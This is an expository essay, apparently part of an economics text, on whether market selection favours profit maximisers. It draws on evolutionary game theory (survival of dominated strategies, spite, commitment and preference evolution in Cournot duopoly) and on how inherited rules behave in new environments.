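Eliminating a dominated strategy doesn't necessarily make anyone better off. A population that starts with 99 percent cooperators earns almost 1 per player at first, but almost nothing once defectors take over. The average payoff can fall because each player's payoff depends on what the others do. If each strategy's payoff were constant, the replicator equation would never lower the average.

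The result also depends on how the model scores strategies. In *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026) multiply payoffs by the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities instead of by the probabilities. These logarithms are negative, so a strategy with higher payoffs gets a lower score. The dominant strategy then dies out, and in the prisoner's dilemma cooperation replaces defection. Because the model changes the criterion of success, it doesn't show that selection fails by the usual one.

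### When growth comes in steps

A strategy can also be worse than a random mixture of other strategies, even if no single one of them always beats it. Samuelson and Zhang showed that the replicator equation eliminates these strategies too when time is continuous.

Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, found that a strategy that is always worse than another can survive if the population changes one generation at a time. Their example adds a fourth strategy, D, to rock-paper-scissors. Among the original three, a win pays 2.35, a tie 1 and a loss 0. D earns 1.1 against each of them and 0 against itself, while they each earn 0.1 against D. A player who chooses among rock, paper and scissors at random earns an average of 1.117 against each of those three and 0.1 against D, which is better than D does in every case.

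In each generation, a strategy's new share equals its old share times its payoff, divided by the average payoff. When D is rare, the shares of the original three strategies cycle in widening swings until almost everyone plays one or two of them. The average payoff is then at most 1.0875, so D earns more than the average and its share grows. Some other strategy is always growing faster than D, but which one it is keeps changing. D dies out only if the other three start with exactly equal shares.

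The steps matter because growth compounds. Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, shows that moving to discrete time is like replacing each payoff with its logarithm, which penalizes strategies whose payoffs vary. If each step changes the shares only slightly, the penalty is small and selection again eliminates the dominated strategy. A strategy that is worse than a single alternative dies out even with large steps, because its share falls relative to that alternative's at every step.

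Something similar can happen in continuous time if growth is not proportional to profit. Suppose one type of firm earns $100,000 in even years and nothing in odd years, a second type does the reverse, and a third earns $45,000 every year. A firm that split itself equally between the first two types' methods would earn $50,000 every year, so the third type's method is dominated. But if firms grow in proportion to the square root of their profits, perhaps because large sums are harder to invest well, the steady earners grow about a third faster on average than the others and take over. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, identified the condition that rules this out, which is roughly that each extra dollar of profit adds at least as much growth as the one before.

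Dekel and Scotchmer also let D compete with "optimizers", who choose the best reply to what the population did in the previous period. Optimizers all make the same choice, so they always tie with one another. If half the population are optimizers, they earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55, and the D-players earn 0.5 × 1.1, which is also 0.55. The two types therefore coexist indefinitely. Someone who anticipated the optimizers' next move could earn 1.225, but the optimizers never think that far ahead. Shorter periods don't change this result.

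### A cycle, a copy and a small penalty

In these examples D is worse only than a mixture, or faces rivals who all make the same mistake. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that even a strategy that is always worse than another single strategy can survive in continuous time. Their theorem covers every rule of change that meets four conditions:

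- Small changes in payoffs or shares have only small effects on how the population moves.
- Whenever shares are changing, strategies with higher payoffs tend to be the ones that grow.
- The population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by switching.
- If nobody is using the best strategy, some people discover it and take it up.

The replicator equation violates the last two conditions, because a strategy that nobody uses stays unused. For any rule that meets all four, there is a game in which a dominated strategy survives from most starting points.

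The construction begins with a game in which play never settles, such as rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1 and a loss −2. When most people play rock, others switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. For the general theorem, Hofbauer and Sandholm designed a game in which the population moves away from equilibrium when close to it and back toward it when far away, so it keeps circling.

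They then add an exact copy of scissors, called the twin. Under rules that treat all strategies alike, the twin eventually becomes as common as scissors. They then subtract a small penalty d from the twin's payoff, so it always does worse than scissors. Because a small change in payoffs has only a small effect on how people switch strategies, the population keeps circling close to its old path, with many people still using the twin.

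To see why the twin persists, suppose that people occasionally pick a strategy at random from the full list and switch to it with a probability proportional to how much they would gain. This is the Smith dynamic. The table shows one moment in the cycle, with a penalty of 0.2:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 20% | 60% | 19% | 1% |
| Payoff | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
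| Change in share per unit of time, in points | −60 | −20 | +48 | +32 |

Scissors is better than the twin, but anyone playing rock or paper would still gain by switching to the twin. Equal numbers of people consider the twin and scissors, although scissors has 19 times as many users. The twin's share is therefore growing at 32 times its current size per unit of time, compared with 2.5 times for scissors. Some people leave the twin for scissors, but as long as the cycle continues, others keep switching to the twin from strategies that are doing badly. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, people find a strategy by meeting someone who uses it, so a rare strategy gets few newcomers.

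The proof works only for penalties that are small enough, and it doesn't say how small. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore computed the cycle for this game under two rules. Under the Smith dynamic, people compare a new strategy's payoff with their own. Under the other rule, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, they compare it with the population's average:

| Share that the twin keeps reaching | Largest penalty, comparing with own payoff | Largest penalty, comparing with the average |
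|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.22 |

The penalty of 0.31 is about a tenth of the difference between winning and losing, which is 3. The twin does better when people compare its payoff with their own, because those who are doing badly will switch to almost any other strategy.

The theorem also shows that the positive result is fragile. Under the replicator equation, two identical strategies keep whatever ratio they started with, so even a tiny penalty on one makes its share shrink relative to the other's. But if anything pulls their shares together, however weakly, a small enough penalty can't overcome that pull. Hofbauer and Sandholm give an example in which the replicator rule has nine-tenths of the weight and the Smith rule one-tenth, and the penalized twin survives.

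Dominated strategies still die out under some other departures from the replicator equation. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024) studies one in which the similarity between strategies affects how they spread, and a strategy with a higher payoff doesn't always grow faster. How quickly dominated strategies die out depends on these similarities.

### Imitation can have the same effect

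Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem applies only when people discover strategies that nobody is using. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) showed that dominated strategies can also survive when people only imitate. The standard models of imitation assume that each person meets one other person at random and decides whether to copy her. This gives no advantage to rare or common strategies, but other plausible ways of choosing whom to copy favor one or the other.

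Suppose you already know how your own strategy works, so you look for someone who uses a different one and give up after m attempts. If almost everyone uses strategy 1, its users will typically meet one another and keep looking, which gives them up to m chances to find a user of strategy 2. Users of strategy 2 find someone different almost immediately. Now suppose that people adopt the other strategy with a probability proportional to its payoff u. The flows in the two directions balance when

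$$u_2\,(1+x_1+\dots+x_1^{m-1}) = u_1\,(1+x_2+\dots+x_2^{m-1})$$

When strategy 2 is rare, the bracket on the left is close to m and the one on the right is close to 1. The worse strategy therefore survives whenever it earns more than 1/m of what the better one earns. Solving the equation gives its long-run share:

| Payoff of the worse strategy, as a share of the better one's | Up to 2 attempts | Up to 5 attempts |
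|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 13% |
| 50% | 0% | 29% |
| 80% | 33% | 43% |
| 90% | 42% | 47% |

This game has only two strategies, with constant payoffs, and nothing cycles. But people never compare the other strategy's payoff with their own, so some switch to the worse one. Mertikopoulos and Viossat acknowledge that this is debatable. When people do compare payoffs, dominated strategies can still survive, but only if play or the environment keeps changing.

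Following the majority can be even more harmful. Suppose each person looks at three others, considers the strategy that most of them use, and again adopts it with a probability proportional to its payoff. If the worse of two strategies earns 80 percent as much as the better one, it takes over the whole population whenever it starts with more than about 61 percent. Alchian thought that firms would copy what successful firms have in common, but a practice can also be common among successful firms because it is common among all firms.

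### Are these strategies only slightly worse?

A defender of selection could reply that the surviving strategies are only slightly worse and depend on endless cycling. The first point is a good answer to Hofbauer and Sandholm's computed examples. When a tenth of the population uses a twin with a penalty of 0.31, the average player loses only 0.031, or about 1 percent of the difference between winning and losing. The point is weaker against the imitation example, where a third of the population can permanently earn 20 percent less than the rest, which puts the average payoff almost 7 percent below the better one.

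Under Hofbauer and Sandholm's conditions, dominated strategies survive only if the population keeps cycling, because it can rest only at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses a dominated strategy. But Sethi's *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players* shows that when people learn from small samples, trying each action and keeping the one that worked best, a stable outcome can include dominated strategies.

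Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, modeled people who try each action k times, against a new opponent each time, and choose the one with the higher average payoff. Suppose k is 2, the payoffs are those given earlier, and 1 percent of people cooperate. Someone who tries cooperating twice has about a 2 percent chance of meeting a cooperator. If she does, she averages 0.4, while her two tries at defecting most likely earn her nothing, so she chooses to cooperate. About 2 percent of the people who reconsider therefore cooperate, and cooperation spreads until it reaches about 28 percent, where it stays.

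More testing limits how bad a surviving strategy can be. If being the only cooperator lowers a player's payoff by more than 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of trials, a few cooperators cannot spread in a population of defectors. The limit is 1 with 2 trials and 0.1 with 11. In 29 sessions of laboratory experiments, people cooperated 37 percent of the time on average, which Arigapudi and colleagues note is roughly what their model predicts. But errors or concern for the other player could also explain that average.

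People who realize that a strategy is dominated will presumably stop using it. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree, but they argue that in a large, complicated game people may not know the payoffs of every strategy or be able to compare them all. The owners of the Indian textile mills, for example, misjudged many of the better practices.

How much these results matter for firms depends on how good practices spread. If they spread mainly because profitable firms keep their methods and grow in proportion to their profits, the replicator equation is a reasonable model, and a practice that is always worse than another will disappear. But if they spread mainly because other firms adopt them, as Nelson reports, whether worse practices disappear depends on whom firms copy and how carefully they compare results.

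## Motives that earn more by not aiming at profit

Selection can act on what firms and traders want as well as on what they do. In a model of indirect evolution, agents choose according to their motives, while selection acts on the material payoffs of those choices. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, trace this approach to a 1992 paper by Güth and Yaari. In its example, two players know each other's preferences, and a taste for reciprocity is evolutionarily stable.

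Alger and Weibull show that aiming at profit is the best way to earn it when each agent's payoff depends only on its own choices. When agents affect one another's payoffs, as two rival firms do, another aim can earn more.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price in dollars is 12 minus their total output. A firm that expects its rival to make q units earns the most by making (12 − q)/2 units. If both firms do this, each makes 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16.

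### Losing money to hurt a rival more

If firm A makes 6 units while firm B stays at 4, the price falls to $2. A earns $12 and B earns $8, so A gives up $4 to cost B $8. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this behavior "spiteful" and uses it to argue against Friedman. A spiteful firm is less likely to survive than if it maximized profit, but it can still be more likely to survive than its competitors.

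A's lead over B is the price times the difference in their outputs, which we can rearrange:

$$\pi_A-\pi_B=(12-q_A-q_B)(q_A-q_B)=q_A(12-q_A)-q_B(12-q_B)$$

Only the first term depends on A's output, and it is largest when A makes 6 units. A firm that wants the biggest possible lead should therefore make 6 units whatever its rival does. If both firms do this, the price is zero and neither earns anything.

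Firms can end up there without any ill will. Vega-Redondo (1996) studied firms that tend to copy whatever has been successful and occasionally experiment. In the long run, they all choose the output that would maximize profit if they could not affect the price. In our example, that happens when the price equals the marginal cost of zero:

| Event | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
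| Both firms maximize profit | 4 and 4 | $4 | $16 and $16 |
| A tries 5 units | 5 and 4 | $3 | $15 and $12 |
| B copies A | 5 and 5 | $2 | $10 and $10 |
| A tries 6 units | 6 and 5 | $1 | $6 and $5 |
| B copies A | 6 and 6 | $0 | $0 and $0 |
| A tries going back to 4 | 4 and 6 | $2 | $8 and $12 |

In the last row, A has raised its profit from $0 to $8. But B now earns $12, so A concludes that 6 units is the better choice and goes back to it. The firms make this mistake because they compare their profits with each other's and never with their own past profits.

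*Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) shows that this result fails if the firms' costs differ even slightly. Suppose both firms make 5 units, but each unit costs B 10 cents. If A cuts its output to 4.9, the price rises to $2.10, and A earns $10.29 while B earns $10.00. B then copies A's output, even though A earned more because of its lower costs. Small steps like this can lower output as well as raise it, and in the long run the firms spend some time at every level of output they might share. In the paper's laboratory experiments, however, the competitive outcome still predicted market outcomes well.

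Spite helps a firm survive only if survival depends on doing better than its rival. Suppose each firm owes its creditors $10 per period. Two profit maximizers can both pay. If A makes 6 units, B can earn at most $9, so B goes bankrupt and A can then earn $36 as a monopolist. If the firms owed only $5 each, both would survive and A would have wasted its money. A patient profit maximizer might also drive B out, so B's bankruptcy wouldn't show that A was spiteful.

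Spite also works poorly when selection compares firms across many markets. Making d units more than 4 costs A d² dollars and costs B 4d dollars, but it doesn't affect firms elsewhere. If there are N such markets, A earns more than the average of all the other firms only if

$$d<\frac{4}{2N-1}$$

With one market, any excess below 4 units puts A ahead. The limit falls to 1.33 units with two markets and 0.04 units with 50, so in a large population spite puts A ahead only if the excess is very small.

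It also matters less when a market has many firms. With eleven firms, profit maximizers would already push the price down to $1, so spiteful firms could lower it only a little further.

### An error that makes a rival back down

A firm can also increase its profit by not aiming at profit. Suppose A's manager wrongly believes that the price is 15 minus total output. B's manager knows that it is 12 minus total output and knows about A's error. A then makes half of 15 − q<sub>B</sub> and B makes half of 12 − q<sub>A</sub>, so A makes 6 units and B makes 3. A's manager expects a price of $6 but gets $3. A still earns $18, $2 more than it would have earned with an accurate manager, and B earns $9.

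A's output is the same as in the spite example, but now B cuts back because it knows that A will keep producing a lot. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that this kind of commitment can be an advantage. The error can spread even in a large population, because A earns more than maximizers do elsewhere.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, explain why this is so common. An error has a direct effect on profit, through the firm's own choices, and an indirect effect, through its rivals' responses. If A's manager overestimates the 12 by e dollars, A's profit is

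$$16-\frac{e^2}{4}\ \text{ if B stays at 4 units,}\qquad 16+\frac{4e}{3}-\frac{2e^2}{9}\ \text{ if B sees the error and responds.}$$

An error of 10 cents costs A a quarter of a cent if B doesn't respond, but gains it 13 cents if B does. The loss is small because A starts at its most profitable output, where small changes in output barely affect profit.

Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's motives, some degree of distortion raises that player's payoff if the other players can observe it. Selection therefore doesn't lead to a population of pure payoff maximizers. The theorem applies to games in which players can adjust their actions by small amounts, as firms can adjust their output. Which bias helps depends on the game. In some games a player gains from pessimism rather than optimism, and too much of a helpful bias can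 be harmful.

### When both firms are wrong

The best error depends on what the rival believes. Suppose A's manager thinks the price is a<sub>A</sub> minus total output, and B's manager thinks it is a<sub>B</sub> minus total output. If each firm responds to the other, A makes (2a<sub>A</sub> − a<sub>B</sub>)/3 units, and its actual profit is

$$\pi_A=\left(12-\frac{a_A+a_B}{3}\right)\frac{2a_A-a_B}{3}$$

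This is largest when

$$a_A=18-\frac{a_B}{4}$$

The best belief against an accurate rival, whose a<sub>B</sub> is 12, is therefore 15. Against a rival who believes 15, it is 14.25. If each firm keeps moving to its best belief against the other's, each change is a quarter the size of the last, and both beliefs settle at 14.4. Each firm then makes 4.8 units, the price is $2.40 and each earns $11.52.

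*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that selection can take a whole population to such a point. The model starts with people of every degree of optimism and pessimism within some range. They meet in random pairs, and types with higher payoffs become more common until everyone has the same optimistic error. The theorem covers products that are not quite identical, and its formula approaches our 14.4 as the products become more alike.

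We can compare accurate managers with those who believe 14.4:

| Profit of a firm whose manager believes | Rival's manager believes 12 | Rival's manager believes 14.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $16.00 | $10.24 |
| 14.4 | $17.92 | $11.52 |

The deluded manager earns more against either type of rival, so the accurate belief is strictly dominated in this comparison. As in the prisoner's dilemma, selection eliminates the dominated type and leaves all the managers earning less. But customers benefit, because the price falls from $4 to $2.40.

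The market also looks more competitive than it is. Four profit-maximizing firms would make 9.6 units in total and sell them for $2.40 each, as the two deluded firms do. An economist who knew only the price and total output could conclude that the market had four profit-maximizing firms.

More competitors don't weaken the advantage of commitment the way they weaken the advantage of spite. If a firm has ten accurate rivals, and they all see that its manager's error will lead her to make 6 units, the firm earns $3.27, compared with $1 if all eleven firms maximize profit. But this assumes that the firm can supply half the market at the same cost per unit as a small share of it, and that all ten rivals watch it closely.

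Optimism can sometimes make both firms richer. Suppose each unit B makes raises A's price by 50 cents, and vice versa, as might happen with a ski lift and a nearby hotel. An optimistic firm then encourages its partner to expand, which benefits both. By Heifetz and colleagues' formula, the stable error is about $1.09, and each firm earns $66.64 instead of $64.

The same article finds that altruism can spread under these conditions, as can modest spite when firms hurt each other. If an extra unit from a rival lowers a firm's price 30 percent as much as an extra unit of its own does, an owner with the stable degree of spite would give up $1 to cost the rival about $7.67. Unlike the spite that Schaffer describes, this kind raises the firm's own profit, because rivals cut their output when they see it.

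*Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (Kyle and Wang, 1997) applies the idea to two informed traders. In its model, an overconfident trader can earn more than a rational opponent, and more than he would if he were rational. For some parameter values, two competing funds both hire overconfident managers, although both would do better if neither did. The overconfident traders who bet on their own coins lost because their errors did not change what anyone else did.

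### Hiring someone with the right motive

An owner who cares only about profit can get the same advantage from a manager with accurate beliefs. Suppose the manager's pay depends on the firm's profit plus $2.40 for every unit sold. She then chooses her output q to maximize

$$(12-Q)\,q+2.4\,q=(14.4-Q)\,q$$

where Q is total output. This is exactly what a manager who wrongly believed 14.4 would maximize. The owner can scale the whole package down so that it costs little, because doing so doesn't change the manager's choice.

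In Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), when firms compete by choosing quantities, each owner rewards the manager more for extra output than a contract based on profit alone would. This distortion is smaller if owners are uncertain about costs when they write the contracts, and larger if the firms' costs tend to move together.

Fershtman and Judd find the opposite when firms sell different products and compete by setting prices. A manager with a bonus for volume would cut the price, and rivals who expected this would cut theirs too. The owner earns more with a manager who is reluctant to chase sales, because her higher price encourages rivals to raise theirs.

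Managers who pursue sales at the expense of profit, like those in the models Machlup discussed, may thus earn their owners more than profit maximizers would. It is then unclear whether "the firm" maximizes profit, because the owner does so when choosing the manager's contract but the manager does not when deciding how much to produce.

A bonus is also a more reliable commitment than a false belief. When both managers believe 14.4, each expects a price of $4.80 and gets $2.40 every time, which they would presumably notice. Heifetz and colleagues respond that people often cling to beliefs despite contrary evidence, and that selection favors such stubbornness here because managers who learn the truth lose their advantage. This explains why selection might not punish stubborn managers, but it is hard to believe that someone who sees the price every day could remain so wrong about it. A manager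 who wants a bonus, or is proud of her firm's market share, can know the true price and still have the same motive.

### What the rival has to see

These advantages of commitment all depend on the rival's response. If A's manager believes the figure is 15 but B doesn't know this and stays at 4 units, A makes 5.5 units and earns $13.75. With an accurate manager it would earn $16, so selection works against the error.

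Heifetz and colleagues also consider cases in between, where rivals see each other's errors in only some of their encounters. In the rest, they know how common each error is in the population but not which one their opponent has. If we extend their formula to identical products, the stable error in our duopoly is 24v/(9 + v), where v is the share of encounters in which rivals see the error:

| Encounters in which rivals see the error | Stable error | Profit of each firm |
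|---|---|---|
| All | $2.40 | $11.52 |
| Half | $1.26 | $13.96 |
| One in ten | $0.26 | $15.63 |
| None | $0 | $16.00 |

Accurate managers take over completely only if nobody ever sees an error, but when rivals rarely see errors, the error that remains is small. Imprecise observation need not have the same effect as rare observation. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz and colleagues study a similar game in which players see each other's motives with random noise. As long as the noise has a maximum size, the population does not converge to profit maximizers.

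Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found much stronger support for self-interest when motives are completely hidden. In that case, self-interested preferences are stable against small disturbances in essentially any standard setting, as long as the population divides into many groups. As with spite, the number of groups matters because a firm in a small population can gain by making the others poorer.

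Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) reached a related result for games with a limited number of strategies. According to *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013), evolution leads people to play a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs if their motives are hidden and they meet at random. Their motives can still differ from self-interest as long as they lead to the same behavior. The result therefore supports treating people as if they maximize their material payoffs, but it can't be used to infer their motives.

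It therefore matters a great deal how visible motives are in practice. Rivals may not need to know a firm's motives if they can watch what it does. Suppose B can't see that A's manager is deluded, but each firm responds every month to what the other did the month before. In the first month, A makes 5.5 units and earns $13.75. In the second, B cuts its output to 3.25 units and A earns $17.88. A soon settles close to 6 units and B close to 3, as if B had known about the error from the start.

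This works only if B keeps giving way. If B's manager thinks ahead, she may realize that A's behavior is profitable only because she gives way, and hold her output at 4 long enough to make A's manager regret it.

Firms also have a reason to fake commitments. Suppose A's manager has accurate beliefs but announces that she believes 15. If B trusts her and makes 3 units, A's best output is 4.5, which earns $20.25. A manager who really believed 15 would earn only $18. Firms that lie would do better than firms that are really committed, until rivals learned to ignore such announcements. Both firms would then go back to making 4 units each.

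A commitment is believable if faking it has serious drawbacks. Heifetz and colleagues mention the economist Robert Frank's example of people who blush when they lie. Someone who could control such reactions would lie more successfully but might also react more slowly to danger. In a version of their model where players face larger penalties for larger misrepresentations of themselves, the bias again survives. Firms might publish their managers' pay contracts, and AI agents might be able to show their code, but this convinces a rival only if there is no secret second contract and the agent actually runs the code it shows.

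In *On the Evolution of Preferences*, Gamba (2011) questions whether motives other than material self-interest must be visible to survive. She argues that this common finding results from an assumption the models make about each stage of the evolutionary process. Even the standard models include an exception to this finding.

### When firms meet their own kind

The exception arises when similar types meet more often than they would by chance, which may happen simply because people with similar preferences live near one another. Alger and Weibull (2013) allow for this in a model where people cannot observe one another's motives. They measure the tendency with an index of assortativity, σ. When newcomers of a different type are very rare, σ is the chance that a newcomer meets another of its own type. It is zero if everyone meets at random and one-half for interactions between siblings.

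Let π(x, y) be the profit of a firm that makes x units when its rival makes y. Alger and Weibull consider agents who maximize

$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y)+\kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the agent would earn if the other agent did the same thing, which Alger and Weibull connect with Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow. The number κ is the agent's degree of morality, and Alger and Weibull show that selection favors κ equal to σ.

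To understand this result, imagine that a rare newcomer makes z units while everyone else makes x. The newcomer meets its own type with probability σ and one of the others with probability 1 − σ, so it earns on average

$$(1-\sigma)\,\pi(z,x)+\sigma\,\pi(z,z)$$

If the existing firms' κ equals σ, they already maximize this quantity, so no newcomer, whatever its motives, can choose a better output.

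In our duopoly, two such firms each make 12/(3 + κ) units:

| Index σ, equal to κ | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | $0 | $0 |
| 0 | 4 | $4 | $16 |
| ½ | 3.43 | $5.14 | $17.63 |
| 1 | 3 | $6 | $18 |

If σ is one-half, a selfish newcomer earns about $16.93, less than the $17.63 the partly moral firms earn. The newcomer takes advantage of partly moral rivals half the time but faces another selfish firm the other half. If firms met at random instead, the newcomer would almost always face a partly moral rival and earn $18.37, so selfishness would spread.

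The first row goes beyond Alger and Weibull's main model, which assumes a very large population, though they note that the index can be negative in a small one. If there are only two firms and one changes its behavior, that firm never meets its own type, while the other firm always does meet the changed type. The index is then −1, and the formula gives the same 6 units that spite does. Spite and morality are thus opposite cases of one principle, and selection favors one or the other depending on who competes with whom.

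A fully moral firm, in this sense, does what would be best for both firms if both did it. This standard leaves out the customers, so its behavior may not look moral to anyone else. Two such firms restrict their output to 3 units each, exactly as a cartel would, and their customers pay $6 instead of $4.

It is also unclear how often firms compete with others of their own kind in this sense. Neighboring firms might copy one another or hire managers from the same schools, which would make σ positive. But a firm can also have reason to enter markets where its rivals are unlike it. A selfish firm, for instance, would look for partly moral rivals, and the more easily it could find them, the less their morality would protect them.

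## What survival says about behavior in new situations

When rivals can't see a firm's motives, selection can preserve many different motives, as long as they lead to the same behavior. Surviving competition therefore doesn't guarantee that a firm will do the most profitable thing in conditions it has never faced, such as a new tax or a change in what customers want.

### Rules with the same record

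A firm's survival doesn't show that its rule will prescribe the best actions in new situations. Winter's distinction between rules and actions implies that competition can't separate two rules that have so far prescribed the same actions. If firms have yet to face ten situations, with three possible actions in each, then 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, rules fit any given record. If each situation has one best action, only one of those rules prescribes it in all ten.

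The firm with the inherited 50 percent markup is an example. If the price elasticity is e at every price, a firm that charges m times its cost earns a profit proportional to

$$(m-1)\,m^{-e}$$

The best markup therefore depends on e but not on cost. If e stays at 3 while unit cost rises from $4 to $5, then $6, a maximizer and the firm with the fixed markup will both charge $6, then $7.50, then $9. An economist with a century of such data could show that the firm responds to costs exactly as the theory predicts, but would still not know how it would respond to a change in elasticity.

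Suppose the firm has a unit cost of $4 and sells 1,600 units a month at $6, for a profit of $3,200. Its customers then become less sensitive to price, and the elasticity falls to 2. If it still sells 1,600 units at $6, its profit stays at $3,200. But it could now earn $3,600 by charging $8 and selling 900 units. A firm that reviews its prices only when profits fall won't look for the better price.

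| Elasticity | Best price as a multiple of cost | Profit that a fixed 50% markup forgoes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | 6% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 2% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 29% |

The loss is small when the elasticity is close to 3, so a little variety in the past would not have given maximizers much of an advantage. If the elasticity had alternated between 2.8 and 3.2, the fixed markup would have cost the firm about a third of 1 percent of its profit. A maximizer that earned 10 percent a year on its capital and reinvested everything would then grow about 0.03 percentage points a year faster than the firm with the fixed markup. At that rate, maximizers would need about 14,000 years to go from 1 percent of the market to half.

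Alchian made predictions only about firms as a group. If the elasticity falls to 2 permanently, firms that already charge twice their cost will gain on the others. On the same assumptions about growth, they would take about 410 years to go from 1 percent of the market to half, so any faster adjustment has to come from firms that search for a better rule. Alchian also noted that success often depends on abandoning a rule at the right time. A firm's past success with its rule doesn't show that it can do this.

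### Organisms in changed environments

The same problem arises with organisms. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue that organisms carry out adaptations, meaning inherited mechanisms that helped their ancestors reproduce, and do not aim at reproduction itself. On this view, to explain why a woman salts her eggs, we should ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how it met their ancestors' needs in the environment where it evolved, rather than how salting her eggs improves her chances of having descendants.

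The two views make different predictions once the environment changes. *Adaptation executors*, an article on the website LessWrong, gives the example of people whose diet has too many calories and too few micronutrients. These people keep the tastes that evolved when calories were scarce. If their taste buds worked to maximize fitness, they would instead start to like lettuce and dislike cheeseburgers.

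Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when a cue that used to guide an animal well leads it astray after the environment changes. Crew, in *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*, describes how two entomologists in Western Australia in 1981 found male jewel beetles courting discarded beer bottles. The males fly a meter or two above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females. As long as females were the only big, shiny brown objects around, a male that pursued such objects behaved as if he could recognize a female.

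One could fairly object that executing instructions and maximizing are not alternatives, since a chess program finds good moves by executing instructions. That still leaves open which changes a mechanism can respond to. A chess program can find good moves in positions that nobody has ever seen. But if the rules changed so that the first player to lose every piece won, it would keep protecting its pieces until someone changed how it scores positions.

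Robert Lucas described a related problem in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. People's decision rules depend on the conditions they face, so a new policy can change those rules and make relationships estimated from old data unreliable. Suppose a government bans imports of a product, which leaves customers with fewer alternatives and lowers the elasticity of demand from 3 to 2. A statistician who extrapolates from past data will predict that domestic firms will keep charging 1.5 times their cost. If the firms maximize profit, they will raise their prices by a third.

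Lucas warned economists not to assume that old rules will persist, but the beetles illustrate that they can. We cannot tell from data before the ban whether firms will keep their old rules, because both kinds of firm charged 1.5 times cost. Lucas thought that people using crude rules of thumb would come close to rational behavior if they revised the rules from experience and conditions were reasonably stable. When a ban first takes effect, firms have no experience with it.

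### When the environment leaves little choice

In 1994 the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn proposed a more limited use of rational-choice theory, which explains behavior by assuming that people choose what best serves their aims. They considered the theory most credible "under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained" (quoted in Protevi 2016, *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*). Under those conditions, an economist can infer a firm's interests from its position in the market, whatever its managers think, and predictions based on those interests still hold if other managers take over. Satz and Ferejohn also find political parties much more predictable than individual voters, because parties have to compete for votes, while a voter loses almost nothing by following a whim.

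Suppose a loaf costs a bakery $3.00 to make, and a rival across the street sells the same bread for $3.05. The bakery loses money if it charges less than $3.00 and sells nothing if it charges more than $3.05, so we can predict its price to within 5 cents without knowing anything about the baker. If the rival closes and customers will pay up to $6, the bakery can survive at a wide range of prices. The baker might try to maximize her profit, charge what she thinks is fair, or keep the old price out of habit, and we can't predict which from the fact that she survived while the rival was open.

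A prediction about a new situation can therefore be sound if the same constraint applies. If a new tax adds 20 cents to the cost of a loaf at both bakeries, neither can survive for long charging less than $3.20, even if neither has ever paid such a tax. Satz and Ferejohn warn against using such successful predictions to build a general theory of human psychology.

Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, argues that the theory can explain why a behavior is robust, even if it doesn't explain how the behavior began or what has kept it going. The baker might set her price by habit but reconsider it whenever she lost money. Her self-interest would then explain why the price never stays below cost for long, even though self-interest normally has no effect on what she charges. But this is a claim about what she would do in conditions that may never have occurred,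 and her survival in other conditions is no evidence for it. To test it, we would need to know what she, or bakers like her, did when they lost money.

### How much variety would favor a maximizer

The economist Arthur Robson offers the best reply to these doubts. He argues that if past conditions varied enough, every fixed rule would have failed at some point, and only agents with a general ability to pursue a goal would have coped.

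Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers individuals who choose repeatedly between options with unknown odds, like a gambler with two slot machines. An individual who inherits the right utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is, can use a simple rule of thumb to adapt quickly to any odds without forming beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves a converse, that an individual following any rule that is optimal for all possible odds must choose as if they had that utility function.

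The converse requires a rule that works for all odds, but survivors have faced only some of the possible conditions. Suppose a firm charges 1.5 times its cost in normal times and twice its cost when customers are less sensitive to price. This rule works when the elasticity of demand is 3 or 2 but may fail when it is 4. An agent can handle any limited set of conditions with a list of responses, so more varied conditions favor a general rule only if they make the list too burdensome.

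Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares the two methods for an individual choosing between goods presented in pairs. With N goods, a list of the correct choices needs N(N − 1)/2 entries, while a utility function needs only N scores and a way to compare them. For 10 goods, that means 45 entries against 10 scores, and for 1,000 goods, 499,500 entries against 1,000 scores.

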